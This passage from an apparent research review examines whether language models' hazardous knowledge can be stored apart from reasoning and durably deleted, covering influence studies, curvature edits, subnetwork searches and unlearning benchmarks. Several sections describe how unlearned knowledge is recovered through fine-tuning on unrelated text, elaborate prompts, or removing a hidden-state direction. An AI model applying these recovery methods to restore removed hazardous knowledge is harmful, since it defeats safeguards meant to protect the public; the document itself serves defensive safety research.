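Another way to compare facts and reasoning is to trace each back to the training data. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) did this in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* for two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion weights. They gave each model 40 factual questions and 40 simple math problems, such as finding the slope of a line through two points. They then ranked 5 million pretraining documents by their influence on each answer.

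A document's influence is an estimate of how the answer's probability would change if the developer had left that document out. Retraining the model for each document would cost far too much, so researchers approximate the effect. Up to scaling, the usual formula is

influence = ∇L(answer)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(document)

where L is the training loss. Each ∇L is a list showing how the loss on that text changes with each weight. If the two lists broadly agree, a training step on the document also makes the answer more likely. The matrix H measures how firmly the training data as a whole holds the weights in place, and its inverse gives less credit to changes that the data would resist.

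The 500 most influential documents included the answer for 55% of the factual questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger. For the math problems, they included it twice with the smaller model and never with the larger, although the sample contained worked steps for at least 13 of the 20 arithmetic problems. The influential documents for math tended to show a method instead. For the slope problems, a document with the formula or a program for it was among the top 100 for 16 of 20 problems with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger. A document that helped with one slope problem also tended to help with the others, while the influential documents for factual questions mostly differed from one question to the next.

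Both sides can use this result. The defender can point out that facts and methods come from largely different documents, so a developer might be able to remove the documents that state hazardous facts and keep those that teach reasoning. But the models also learned their methods from documents. If a model learns hazardous methods the way it learns to calculate slopes, many documents each contribute a little, and removing a short list of them would not remove the skill.

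The study also doesn't show whether facts and methods are stored in different weights, because two very different documents can change the same ones. Influence scores are only estimates. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) tested such estimates on small models by training each with and without the sentences that carried a particular fact or grammatical pattern. The examples that scored as influential were relevant on average, but did not always contain the fact or pattern. Ruis and colleagues also searched only a sample of the training data, so they may have missed rare documents that matter more for math. They consider this unlikely, since the documents they found were clearly relevant.

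Other experiments also suggest that facts and reasoning are hard to separate. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) found that Gemini 2.5 Flash recalls a fact better after writing out related ones, even though its notes rarely contain multi-step logic. Reasoning of this kind is part of how the model retrieves what it knows. *Procedural Knowledge at Scale Improves Reasoning* (2026) found that models gain more from solution plans and checking methods in their prompts than from definitions and formulas. If written procedures work this well from outside the weights, a removable store could hold hazardous methods as well as facts.

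Some researchers treat the mixture as a fault of training that they can reduce. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) calls it "knowledge-reasoning entanglement" and trains a model on abstract data generated by simple algorithms before training it on any ordinary text. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) found distinct, reusable structures in models trained this way. This is encouraging for the defender, but a network that learns to reason early can still store facts in the same weights later.

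### Perfect separation and the way back

Suppose that a developer overcomes all this, puts every hazardous fact in a separate store and deletes it, leaving the model's reasoning intact. The argument from re-acquisition holds that the deletion would still not last:

1. After the deletion, the model can still learn, read and reason well. Preserving these abilities was the purpose of the separation.
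2. If a model learns well, someone who has the missing facts can teach it again by fine-tuning.
3. If it reads well, someone can put the facts in its prompt.
4. If it reasons well, it can infer some of the missing facts from those that remain.
5. So people who have the facts, or enough related ones, can undo the deletion.

Most of the case for separation still holds even if a model can be re-taught the deleted facts. Separation is meant to make a deletion last only until someone supplies the facts again, though it is uncertain how long that would be. Re-teaching also differs from recovering leftover knowledge. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024), fine-tuning on a small set of texts restored removed knowledge to unlearned models, but the same texts taught nothing useful about it to a model that had never had it. After perfect separation, an attacker would have to find data that actually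 teaches the facts.

A model can use facts from its prompt as well as from its weights, so removed knowledge can be put back. *UnUnlearning* (2024) argues that someone can describe the missing knowledge in the prompt and get the same results as from the original model, even after exact unlearning, which leaves the model as if it had never seen the data. Separation may make the problem worse. *Forget to Know, Remember to Use* (2025) found that current unlearning methods often stop a model from using the removed information even when the prompt contains the correct answer. The paper treats this as a defect, since it also affects people with legitimate documents, and modifies the methods to correct it. A model with intact reasoning would not have this defect, so it would also lack the accidental protection against people supplying hazardous knowledge in the prompt.

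Facts in a prompt may be less useful than facts a model learned in training. Wang and colleagues built a comparison puzzle in which each question required finding the right connections among thousands of facts. A small network trained on these facts scored 99.3%, whereas GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, with the facts in their prompts, scored at most 37.3%. Guessing would score 33.3%. But those two models are old, and Greenblatt found that the later Claude Opus 4.5 could complete two and three lookups perfectly from tables in its prompt if the prompt repeated them. That task is much easier than Wang and colleagues' puzzle, but the result suggests that a defender should not rely on models being bad at using facts in their prompts.

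A model can sometimes infer a deleted fact from those that remain, which undermines the claim that the hazardous facts are in the store "and nowhere else". In an example from *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025), a model unlearned that Bridgewater Township is in Somerset County, New Jersey. It retained the facts that the township borders Bernardsville and that Bernardsville is in Somerset County, which are enough for a good guess. Deleting the fact therefore left some information about it in two harmless ones. In their comparison puzzle, Wang and colleagues also withheld some entities' values from training and supplied only comparisons with other entities, and the network inferred most of the missing values.

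A developer could also delete the related facts, but that would remove harmless knowledge of the subject, as RMU did with virology. Inference also has limits, since scientists know many practical details only from experiment. The argument depends heavily on how much hazardous knowledge is of this kind.

### Cost as the measure

The defender's main reply is that no removal can withstand unlimited effort, so removal should be judged by how much effort an attacker needs to put the knowledge back. Making this harder is useful even if it never becomes impossible. Someone who has to supply the facts must first find them, tell correct ones from errors and put them in a usable form. People who can do all this need the model least, and the rest can no longer get the facts from it.

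Teaching a model a fact may also not enable it to reason with that fact. He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, fine-tuned looped networks that could already answer two-hop questions on 2,000 new facts. The networks could use a new fact right away in the first step, but not in the second. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, found that language models scored 0% at combining two invented facts learned separately by fine-tuning, though they succeeded when both facts had appeared in the same document or when one came from pretraining. These failures offer little protection in practice, since a model that can write out its steps needs only one fact at a time.

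Someone who doubts durability can answer that the knowledge has to be restored only once. After one capable group has re-taught an open-weight model, it can publish the new weights for anyone to download. A model that can search the internet may also find published facts without the user's help. Ordinary unlearning and data filtering already make hazardous knowledge harder to restore, so separation is worthwhile only if it makes restoration harder than they do or damages the model less.

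### The questions in dispute

Defenders of separation, those who see shared machinery and those who expect re-acquisition disagree on several questions of fact:

1. Do ordinary networks keep facts and reasoning in different weights? Defenders need at least a usable difference. If the machinery is shared, removing facts thoroughly should damage reasoning.
2. When unlearned knowledge returns after fine-tuning, was it in the weights all along? Defenders think it mostly was, which is their reason for wanting a store they can delete. If fine-tuning mostly teaches the knowledge anew, separation gains them little.
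3. Can a developer train a model so that hazardous knowledge stays in removable parts, including any extra copies that reasoning calls for?
4. Can a developer move the knowledge into such parts after training, when it is already spread through the weights?
5. If a model reads its facts from an external store, do its main weights stay free of them, and does it reason with them as well as a model that has absorbed them?
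6. How much hazardous knowledge consists of procedures, and how much could a model infer from harmless knowledge of the same subject? The larger these shares are, the less a deleted store of facts achieves.
7. How much data, computing and skill does it take to teach the knowledge to a model that never had it? Defenders need this to be far more than it takes to reverse ordinary unlearning. Those who expect re-acquisition think the cost is modest and will fall as models become better learners.

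## Whether ordinary networks keep facts and reasoning in different weights

Researchers first looked for a division between layers. *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) summarizes work that links factual recall to lower and middle MLP layers, and arithmetic and multi-step reasoning to upper layers. It describes this as partial specialization that does not imply a strict separation. The two-hop experiments support this view, since the upper blocks there needed their own facts.

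Some of the early evidence came from causal tracing, a method from 2022. A researcher garbles the subject of a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", so that the model no longer answers "Paris", and then restores the original hidden states in one place at a time. If restoring a hidden state brings the answer back, the fact presumably passes through that place. However, Hase and colleagues found in 2023 that the success of an edit does not depend on targeting the places that such methods pick out, as Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) recount in *LACUNA*. Causal tracing had seemed to show developers which layers to edit, but knowing where a fact passes through a network is apparently not enough to know which weights to change.

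The best evidence of a separation between facts and reasoning in ordinary models comes from Merullo and colleagues at Goodfire, a company that studies how AI models work internally. They divide the weights by how widely the model uses them, instead of by layer.

### Why memorized text lies in flat directions

A network's loss depends on the values of all its weights. Training ends near a local minimum of the loss, and the curvature measures how sharply the loss rises as the weights move away from that point. The curvature differs between directions, and a single direction can combine changes to many weights, such as raising one by 0.2 and lowering another by 0.1.

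The loss on a single memorized passage curves sharply along some directions in weight space. The model reproduces the passage only because certain weights have almost exactly the right values, so a small change to them makes the loss on that passage jump. Hardly any other text depends on those values, so the loss averaged over many texts is nearly flat along the same directions. It stays curved along directions that matter for most texts.

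Two weights are enough to show the reversal. Suppose that a model has weights a and b, both equal to 1 after training on 100 texts. Ninety-nine texts are ordinary and depend only on a. The last is memorized and depends only on b. The curvature for each text is a two-by-two matrix, and because no text here uses both weights, only the two diagonal entries matter:

| | Curvature along a | Curvature along b |
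|---|---|---|
| Each ordinary text | 1 | 0 |
| The memorized text | 0 | 20 |
| Average over all 100 | 0.99 | 0.20 |

Taken alone, the memorized text has twenty times the curvature of an ordinary one, but in the average, its direction, b, is about five times flatter than the shared direction, a. The loss rises by half the curvature times the square of the change, so setting b to zero adds 10 to the loss on the memorized text but only 0.1 to the average loss. Setting a to zero would add about 0.5 to the average. Someone who knew only the bottom row, and had no list of memorized texts, could therefore delete b and be fairly sure of removing something narrow.

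*Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks* (Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule that averaging over a dataset of N texts shrinks a direction's curvature by a factor of about N if the direction serves only one text. When many texts share a direction, their contributions to its curvature add up.

### An edit that keeps only the curved part

In a real model, the useful directions mix many weights, and finding them exactly would take too much computation. A weight matrix with 4,000 rows and 10,000 columns has 40 million weights. Its curvature matrix has a row and a column for each weight, which makes 1.6 quadrillion entries.

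Merullo and colleagues use a shortcut called K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature). It starts from the Fisher information matrix, F, which measures how sensitive the model's predictions are to changes in the weights and stands in for the average curvature. K-FAC approximates the part of F that belongs to one weight matrix as

F ≈ G ⊗ A, with G = average of g·gᵀ and A = average of a·aᵀ

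Here a is the list of numbers that enters the weight matrix for one token, and g is the gradient at its output, which measures how the loss responds to each output number. The symbol ⊗ means that every entry of G multiplies every entry of A. In the example, A has 100 million entries and G has 16 million, which a computer can handle. But combining them this way assumes that inputs and gradients vary independently, which is only roughly true.

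G and A each have a set of natural directions, their eigenvectors, and an eigenvalue that gives the strength of each one. Pairing direction i of G with direction j of A gives one component of the weight matrix, and its curvature is the product of the two eigenvalues, λᵢμⱼ. The edit has four steps:

1. Run a sample of training text through the model to estimate G and A.
2. Rewrite the weight matrix as a sum of these components.
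3. Rank the components by curvature and keep the highest until they account for a chosen share of the total.
4. Set the rest to zero.

For a two-by-two weight matrix with eigenvalues of 4 and 1 for G, and 9 and 1 for A, the four components have curvatures of 36, 9, 4 and 1, which add up to 50. Keeping 60% of the curvature requires a total of at least 30. The first component alone exceeds that, so a threshold that seems cautious deletes three of the matrix's four components.

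Merullo and colleagues applied the edit to OLMo-2 7B, whose training data is public, and used about 20 million tokens to estimate the curvature. They changed two of the three weight matrices in the MLP layers of blocks 23, 24 and 25, out of 32, and kept 60% of the curvature. Before editing, they had checked that memorized text activates the flat directions more strongly than other text does. At the input to the MLP layer of block 22, memorized text activated the flattest half of the directions 23% more strongly, while other text activated the most curved tenth 26% more strongly.

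### What the edit removed

For the main test, Merullo and colleagues collected 1,000 training passages that the model could recite from a 64-token prompt. They used half to choose the layers and the threshold, and the other half for testing. They also tested whether the model could supply the last eight tokens of each of 512 historical quotations. The table shows these results and those from some of their other tasks.

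| OLMo-2 7B, accuracy (%) | Before | After | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reciting training passages | 99.9 | 3.4 | 3% |
| Reciting historical quotations | 99.9 | 16.1 | 16% |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 29.2 | 11.6 | 40% |
| School math word problems (GSM8K) | 67.5 | 44.7 | 66% |
| Facts from memory (PopQA) | 80.7 | 59.8 | 74% |
| Facts from memory (TriviaQA) | 78.0 | 64.8 | 83% |
| Facts with the source in the prompt (TriviaQA) | 76.0 | 72.0 | 95% |
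| Logical deduction, seven objects | 32.8 | 30.4 | 93% |
| True-or-false logic expressions | 76.4 | 81.2 | 106% |

Recitation nearly disappeared, while logical reasoning held up or even improved, as a defender of separation would hope. The model also answered TriviaQA questions almost as well as before when the relevant article was in its prompt, so it could still read and use facts it could no longer recall. But the edit did some general damage, raising perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 19.0 to 22.8 on ordinary passages.

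The results for the quotations suggest that memorized passages have something in common. Merullo and colleagues compared their curvature edit with BalancedSubnet, an unlearning method that trains on a "forget set" of the specific passages to be removed. BalancedSubnet cut recitation of training passages to 6.0%, but the model could still recite 60% of the quotations, which were not in the forget set. After the curvature edit, which used no forget set, the model could recite only 16.1% of the quotations.

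Factual recall is in the middle of the table, which is a problem for the proposal because facts are what a developer wants to delete, and most of them survived. Accuracy fell far more on rare facts than on common ones. It barely changed for the largest city of a country or the lead singer of a band, but fell by 78% for the chief executives of companies. This makes sense if a lot of text relies on a common fact, because the method then treats the weights behind that fact as general-purpose.

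It also limits how much hazardous knowledge the edit could remove. On the biology questions of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, accuracy fell only from 47.8% to 45.3%. The edit might work better on obscure details, which are arguably more dangerous, but Merullo and colleagues did not test it on hazardous material.

### The arithmetic problem

The arithmetic result is the hardest to reconcile with a clean separation between facts and reasoning. In one word problem, Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The edited model wrote out exactly the same steps as the original and correctly reached 20 + 80 + 160, but then gave the total as 220 instead of 260.

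Merullo and colleagues offer two explanations for why the edit removed arithmetic along with facts. The model may have memorized its sums, in which case its arithmetic is closer to recall than it looks, and the loss is consistent with a separation between facts and reasoning. Or the model may calculate with a precise mechanism that it uses for little else, in which case the edit destroyed a real procedure because it was specialized. The experiments do not settle which explanation is right.

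Either way, the edit separates narrowly used weights from widely used ones, which only partly matches the division between facts and reasoning. A developer who deleted the narrowly used weights to remove the founding date of the World Health Organization might also remove the model's ability to do the subtraction needed to work out the organization's age. Any hazardous fact that the model uses often would remain. Hazardous procedures could be in either group of weights, depending on how specialized they are.

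Goodfire's *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, a plain-language account of the study, connects it to Karpathy's idea of a cognitive core and calls the method "heavy-handed". It raises the possibility of applying the edit and then retraining a few useful abilities, such as arithmetic. If the edit had removed hazardous knowledge, the retraining might also bring some of that knowledge back.

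Merullo and colleagues did not test relearning, but they expect that memorized text may resurface after further fine-tuning. When they shifted the position of the prompts, the edited model reproduced an average of 13.3 tokens exactly, up from 6.6, which hints that the text can resurface even without fine-tuning.

In other networks, the separation is cleaner in some layers than in others. Bernstein and colleagues used networks small enough that they could calculate the exact Fisher matrix for each layer. They trained an image classifier on ordinary pictures plus 500 images of random noise with random labels, which the network could only memorize. When they kept only about 45 of the most curved directions in the first layer, accuracy on ordinary pictures stayed near its maximum, while accuracy on the noise images was below 30%. In the last layer, no cutoff separated the two. In a second experiment,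 they gave 10% of the pictures wrong labels, and some layers separated well only with curvature calculated from correctly labeled pictures.

Bernstein and colleagues also stress that this kind of edit is not unlearning, because a developer can't choose which memorized items it removes. To remove a chosen subject, a developer needs a way to find the weights that store knowledge of that subject specifically.

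### Finding the weights behind chosen facts

Bayazit, Foroutan and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt at this in *Discovering Knowledge-Critical Subnetworks in Pretrained Language Models*. They took small sets of simple facts, such as that a café is a restaurant, and searched for the fewest weights in GPT-2 whose removal would suppress them. The search learned a mask that marks each weight to be kept or removed. It rewarded masks that made the model's predictions about the chosen facts uncertain, and penalized masks that changed its answers on other facts, changed its handling of ordinary text or removed many weights.

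In the smallest GPT-2, the search removed only about 1.4% of the candidate weights. This raised perplexity on the chosen facts by 591, from an average of 162, and hardly changed it on other facts or ordinary text. Removing the same number of random weights raised perplexity on the chosen facts by only 24.

Repeating the search casts doubt on that apparent localization. From a different random starting point, the method found a set of weights for the same facts that overlapped with the first by only 3% to 4%. Removing three such sets together raised perplexity on the facts about five times as much as removing one, though it also did more damage elsewhere. Many different sets of weights thus seem to contribute to the same facts. Removing one set can disrupt recall, but it leaves the others in place.

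Bayazit and colleagues also tested what happens after fine-tuning, which few studies of this kind do. They removed the weights critical for facts behind 363 commonsense questions, fine-tuned the model on separate training questions and compared it with an intact model that had the same fine-tuning. The damaged model scored 14.4 percentage points lower when fine-tuning changed only the output layer, but only 3.6 points lower when it changed all the weights. In another version, they removed whole neurons (units of the network, each with all its connections) instead of single weights, and full fine-tuning then left no gap. The training questions may have taught the model some of the missing facts, so this recovery does not prove that the facts had stayed in the weights, but it gives little reason to think the removal was durable.

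Removing verbatim text may take far fewer weights. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, studied Pythia, a family of models with published checkpoints from throughout training. At each checkpoint, they simulated a training step on a memorized passage and estimated how much each weight's change lowered the loss on that passage. They then set the most influential weights to zero in the finished model. In the version with a billion weights, removing the top 0.0002 of them, which seems to mean one in 5,000, almost completely stopped it from reciting the 64 sampled memorized passages. When the estimates came from later in training, removing a tenth as many weights was enough. The smaller removals raised the loss on other text by less than 0.1.

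These numbers probably reflect how a model recites memorized passages more than where it stores them. In models of up to a billion weights, disabling a single attention head (one of the parallel units that make up an attention layer) could stop the recitation, yet one head is unlikely to contain dozens of unrelated passages. Most of the weights that Eichin and colleagues zeroed were also in attention layers, even though their analysis found that the learning of memorized passages was strongest in MLP layers. They most likely disabled a pathway that many memories share and left much of the content in place. They did not fine-tune the models afterward, and they leave open how robust the removal is.

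### One fact, several sets of weights

Another difficulty is that a model may not use the same weights each time it needs a fact. In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) tested facts such as a country's official language using several types of question, including open, multiple-choice and two-step questions. For each combination of fact and question type, they searched for a small set of attention heads and MLP neurons that the model needed only for that combination.

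They found such sets in all four models they examined. In OLMo-2 7B, switching off the set for a country's language in one kind of question cut accuracy on those questions by 29% to 89%. Accuracy fell by at most 8% on the same fact in other kinds of question and on other facts in the same kind. Across the models, facts in the second step of a two-step question were the easiest to isolate. This fits the two-hop experiments on invented worlds and suggests that large models trained on ordinary text also keep extra copies of facts.

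Evidence from training also suggests that OLMo-3 7B does not draw on a single store of facts. Elhelo and colleagues followed the model through 105 checkpoints and looked for facts it could already retrieve in one kind of question. With a single store, each of these facts should also have become available in every other kind of question the model could handle. In 48% of cases, the fact did not appear when expected.

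The most worrying result for unlearning is that written reasoning can partly make up for switched-off weights. In Gemma-2 9B, switching off the set for one kind of question lowered accuracy by 20% to 72% when the model answered directly, but only by 12% to 30% when it first wrote out its reasoning. Writing seems to let the model reach the fact through weights that it uses for other kinds of question. A developer who stopped the model from using a fact in direct answers could therefore leave it available to anyone who asks the model to reason first.

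WMDP has the same weakness as a test because it mostly uses multiple-choice questions. A method could lower the score by disrupting the weights used for multiple choice while the model still gave the facts in open answers. But the sets of weights for multiple choice overlapped more with the other sets than those for open questions did, so it would be harder to disrupt them without affecting other kinds of question.

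These results need some caution because the search rewards sets that affect only one kind of question. It can show that such sets exist, but not that the model shares nothing between them. Elhelo and colleagues also used well-known facts that the models could retrieve reliably, and they did not test whether a removed fact returned after fine-tuning.

### When the location is known

Nobody knows which weights an ordinary model uses to store a fact, so researchers can't check these studies' findings against the truth. They can compare one localization method with another, but both might be wrong. Boglioni and colleagues avoid this problem in their test, LACUNA, by planting facts in known weights.

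Boglioni and colleagues continued training two OLMo models, with about 1 billion and 7 billion weights, on ordinary text mixed with the personal details of 1,200 invented people. They divided the people into six groups and gave each group its own random 5% of the weights in most of the network. Text about a group could change only that group's weights, while ordinary text could change all of them. With 1% or 2% of the weights per group, the models did not memorize enough of the details. The researchers then tested whether three unlearning methods could remove the details of some groups and keep those of the others.

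To measure precision, Boglioni and colleagues compared how much each method changed the weights with planted details and the weights without them. The score is the probability that a randomly chosen weight with planted details changed more than a randomly chosen weight without them, so 0.5 is chance. The three methods scored between 0.500 and 0.516, while a comparison method that was given the weights to edit scored about 0.91. SimNPO, one of the three, still suppressed the details well, so good behavior on a forget set is weak evidence that a method has found the weights that store the facts.

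The test may be harder in one respect than working with an ordinarily trained network, because the planted weights are scattered at random and leave no pattern for a method to detect. Ordinary training might store related facts in a more orderly way.

Boglioni and colleagues also tested relearning by fine-tuning the unlearned models on details of other invented people and counting how many of 100 removed profiles leaked in 200 attempts. The method that was given the location leaked the fewest email addresses. But for phone and driver's license numbers, SimNPO did just as well, even though it had missed the right weights. The test was mild, since the fine-tuning changed only the last two blocks, which contained none of the planted details.

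Knowing the location had a clearer advantage in preserving the models' general ability. In the larger model, SimNPO lowered the MMLU score by 25 to 31 points, depending on the kind of detail it had to remove, while the method that used the known location lowered it by at most 1.5 points. This supports the first premise of the case for separation, that forceful unlearning harms general ability when it cannot single out the facts. The support is limited because SimNPO lowered the smaller model's score by no more than 3 points.

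Ordinary training therefore seems to leave a usable difference between the weights used for recitation and those used for general reasoning, a weaker one between rare facts and reasoning, and very little between common facts and reasoning. None of these differences amounts to a separate store of knowledge. The curvature edit can remove narrow knowledge in bulk but cannot target a chosen subject. Searches for particular facts can target them, but tend to find only one of several sets of weights that hold the same fact. No study here has shown that deleting such weights from an ordinary model prevents serious fine-tuning from restoring the knowledge.

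The best method in LACUNA relied on a record of where the network stored the facts. Boglioni and colleagues had this record only because they controlled the training. They acknowledge that an ordinary model may not store its memories in any small part of the network. For sensitive data, they suggest confining memorization to chosen parts of the network during training, as a method called Memorization Sinks tries to do, instead of searching for it afterward.

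## Why fine-tuning brings unlearned knowledge back

The case for separate stores assumes that when fine-tuning brings back unlearned knowledge, most of it was in the weights all along.

### Hidden knowledge or new learning

Deeb and Roger checked this assumption with their test on independent facts, in which the fine-tuning data cannot teach the facts being scored. They ran it mainly on Llama 3 8B, with three unlearning methods: RMU, gradient ascent with a retain term, and fine-tuning on wrong answers. Any method can lower a score by wrecking the model, so the main results include only runs in which accuracy on retained questions fell by no more than 5%. The unlearning used plain text and the test used multiple-choice questions, which meant that a method could not pass by disrupting a single format. They measured

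recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model ÷ accuracy of the original model

where both accuracies are on the held-out facts, after the same fine-tuning on the other facts. For knowledge from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method.

The 88% recovery rate slightly overstates how much knowledge came back, because guessing alone scores 25%. If the original model scores 64%, recovering 88% of that means scoring about 56%. Subtracting 25 points from both scores gives a recovery of about 80%, which is still far too much for new learning to explain.

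One of Deeb and Roger's four datasets gave the opposite result. It consisted of random names and birthdays, which the model had first learned by fine-tuning. The original version contained some names twice, with different birthdays. In *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, they explain that after they corrected this, their test could no longer recover the birthdays, and unlearning seemed to have really removed them. This is possibly because pretraining presents a fact in many contexts and leaves several copies of it, while a short round of fine-tuning leaves a trace that is easier to reverse. Whatever the reason, a method that works on facts researchers have just inserted may fail on facts from pretraining, where hazardous knowledge mostly comes from.

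Milder tests support the main result. Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) report in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* that fine-tuning on just ten unrelated examples can recover most of the supposedly unlearned abilities. Ten unrelated examples cannot teach a model virology, and neither can the ordinary web pages with which Doshi and Cooper Stickland largely restored their models' answers.

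A more recent study, *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026), tested whether prompts alone could recover unlearned information, without further changes to the weights. The researchers fine-tuned a 3-billion-weight Llama model on the biographies of 200 invented authors and then unlearned two of them. After several of the unlearning methods, the model answered ordinary questions much like one that had never seen the two biographies. But when a second language model wrote and revised prompts to draw out the answers, between 72.8% and 84.3% of the responses leaked information, compared with 87.5% before unlearning. Microsoft Research's blog post about the study, *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026), describes this as a gap between appearing to forget information and resisting attempts to recover it.

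The percentages are less reliable than they look. An automated judge scored each response for how much of the answer it revealed, and any score above 0.2 counted as a leak. When Gupta and colleagues checked ten responses by hand, they agreed with the judge on seven. The main comparison is with the model before unlearning, so it is unclear how often a model that had never seen the biographies would score above 0.2 by guessing. The study still shows that testing with ordinary questions can make unlearning look more effective than it is, but it provides no evidence about fine-tuning.

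### Suppression

The simplest explanation is that unlearning leaves the facts in place and adds a block that keeps them from reaching the output. Fine-tuning then only has to weaken that block to bring the facts back.

In November 2026, Anthropic published research that looked for such blocks inside unlearned models. *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘* ("Anthropic exposes AI's fake forgetting", ifeng, 2026), a Chinese news report, describes tests of 23 unlearned models on WMDP's cybersecurity questions. When the models had to choose a letter, some scored close to 25%. The researchers then dropped the letters and compared the probabilities each model gave to the full text of the four answers. In 14 of the 23 models, the correct answer still had the highest probability for most of the questions the model had answered correctly before unlearning.

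According to ifeng, the researchers found two main kinds of block. In some models, text about cybersecurity set off a disturbance that scrambled the rest of the computation, which is also how RMU is meant to work. The methods with the lowest scores on the standard test worked this way. Other models seemed to reach the answer partway through their layers and then suppress it just before the output. This happened with gradient ascent and with negative preference optimization (NPO), a gentler method that makes the forget set less likely than it was under the original model.

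Small repairs that could not have supplied the missing facts undid some of the blocks. In several models, restoring a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their earlier state was enough to make some of the suppressed answers rank first again. With two other unlearning methods, the researchers removed a single direction from the hidden states, which raised the share of questions on which the correct answer ranked first from 32–47% to 72–84%.

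These findings may also explain why training on unrelated text can reverse unlearning. Methods that blocked the answer near the output made certain neurons 3 to 50 times more active, and these neurons respond to all kinds of text. Training on any ordinary text would tend to bring their activity back toward normal, which would weaken the block.

The block differs from a chatbot's refusal to answer, though. *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models* looked for a direction in the hidden states that controls refusal, using models that had unlearned the WMDP biology material through six methods. Only one model had a clear refusal direction. Removing that direction cut the model's refusal rate from 98% to 0% but restored no knowledge.

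Suppression can also depend on how someone asks. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) found that with five methods, including RMU and NPO, unlearned facts were easier to recover through multi-hop questions than through direct ones in most of the models tested. One would expect this if a model keeps extra copies of its facts for the later steps of reasoning and unlearning mainly blocks direct recall.

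*Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* (2025) based a defense on the suppression explanation. The method divides facts into two groups, A and B. It first unlearns A while keeping B, then unlearns both. The first stage has to create a block that applies to A but not to B. Fine-tuning the model on B later should therefore remove the block that the two groups share but leave A's own block in place. The method made several kinds of unlearning more resistant to relearning. Because it adds blocks rather than erasing facts, its success fits the view that unlearning is mostly suppression. The protection also depends on which facts an attacker has, since fine-tuning on A directly attacks both blocks.

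### Edits to what many facts share

The second explanation concerns where in the weights unlearning makes its changes. A toy model shows why this could matter. Suppose that a network knows five facts, and that its output for fact i is

output = s × wᵢ

where s is a weight that all five facts use, such as one that recognizes the subject, and wᵢ belongs to fact i alone. All the weights start at 1, so every output is 1.

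Unlearning trains the network to lower all five outputs. They all depend on s, so the first gradient step lowers s five times as much as it lowers any single w. If the step takes s from 1 to 0, each w only falls to 0.8. All the outputs are now zero, and the network appears to have forgotten everything. Fine-tuning it on four of the facts mainly raises s again, and the fifth output climbs to about 0.84 even though that fact was not in the training data.

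Now suppose the developer had left s alone and lowered each w to 0. The outputs would again be zero, but fine-tuning on four facts would restore only the weights for those facts. The output for the fifth fact would stay at zero however long training continued, because nothing in the data affects w₅.

The two explanations are compatible. In the first case, the specific weights survive almost intact but are multiplied by zero, which amounts to suppression. The second explanation adds a reason why gradient-based unlearning tends to produce suppression, and suggests directing the edit at whatever is specific to each fact as a remedy.

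Real unlearning does seem to affect many parts of the model that hazardous and harmless knowledge share. Ataee and Triantafillou measured how well Llama-3.1-8B predicted text before and after RMU. Perplexity rose by a factor of about 10,000 on hazardous text and about 100 on harmless text from the same fields, but did not change on general text. A later variant, Adaptive-RMU, changed the weights' sensitivity to hazardous text by 6.4% and to harmless text from those fields by 6.6%. Three of the twelve methods they tested barely changed the weights' sensitivity to either. As they point out, a large change does not prove that knowledge is gone, but these results show that methods often fail to separate hazardous material from harmless material in the same fields.

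Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, traced the changes more closely in the same model. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data varies most, to the model's internal signals on the forget set. A few dominant directions account for most of the variation, and many minor ones account for the rest. Dominant directions tend to carry what many of the texts have in common. Gradient ascent mostly changed the signals along the dominant directions, and fine-tuning on related facts often reversed over 90% of those changes. It reversed much less of the change along minor directions.

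They also derived an approximate formula for the share of the change along direction k that fine-tuning reverses:

share reversed ≈ 1 − exp(−c · σₖ² · T)

Here σₖ² is the amount of variation along the direction, T is the number of fine-tuning steps and c is a constant. Suppose a dominant direction has 100 times the variation of a minor one. When fine-tuning has reversed 95% of the change along the dominant direction, it has reversed only 3% along the minor one. Reversing 95% along the minor direction takes 100 times as many steps.

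According to this formula, a better-placed edit delays the return of the knowledge but does not prevent it. Xiao and colleagues argue separately that even unlimited training on other facts could not reliably rebuild the minor directions, because the gradients from different examples cancel out in those directions. This resembles what happens to w₅ in the toy model. Both arguments treat the network as approximately linear, which is a strong simplification for long fine-tuning.

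### RepSelect

Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026), in *RepSelect*, reached a similar diagnosis and built an unlearning method on it. To compare the weight changes made by unlearning and fine-tuning, they found the principal components of the signals entering the MLP in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B on the WMDP biology material, and calculated how much of each change lay along the 50 strongest. The share was 34% for a model fine-tuned on the forget set, 33% to 41% for four common unlearning methods, and about 6% for RepSelect. These are shares of only the part of the change that falls within the strongest few hundred directions. The contrast was larger in Qwen3.5-9B, at 50% to 62% against about 4% for RepSelect.

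This overlap could be a coincidence, since two changes can occupy the same 50 directions without one undoing the other. Sondej and colleagues got better evidence by confining the unlearning to one band of directions at a time. Edits in the weaker bands generally suppressed the answers more and lost less of their effect during fine-tuning.

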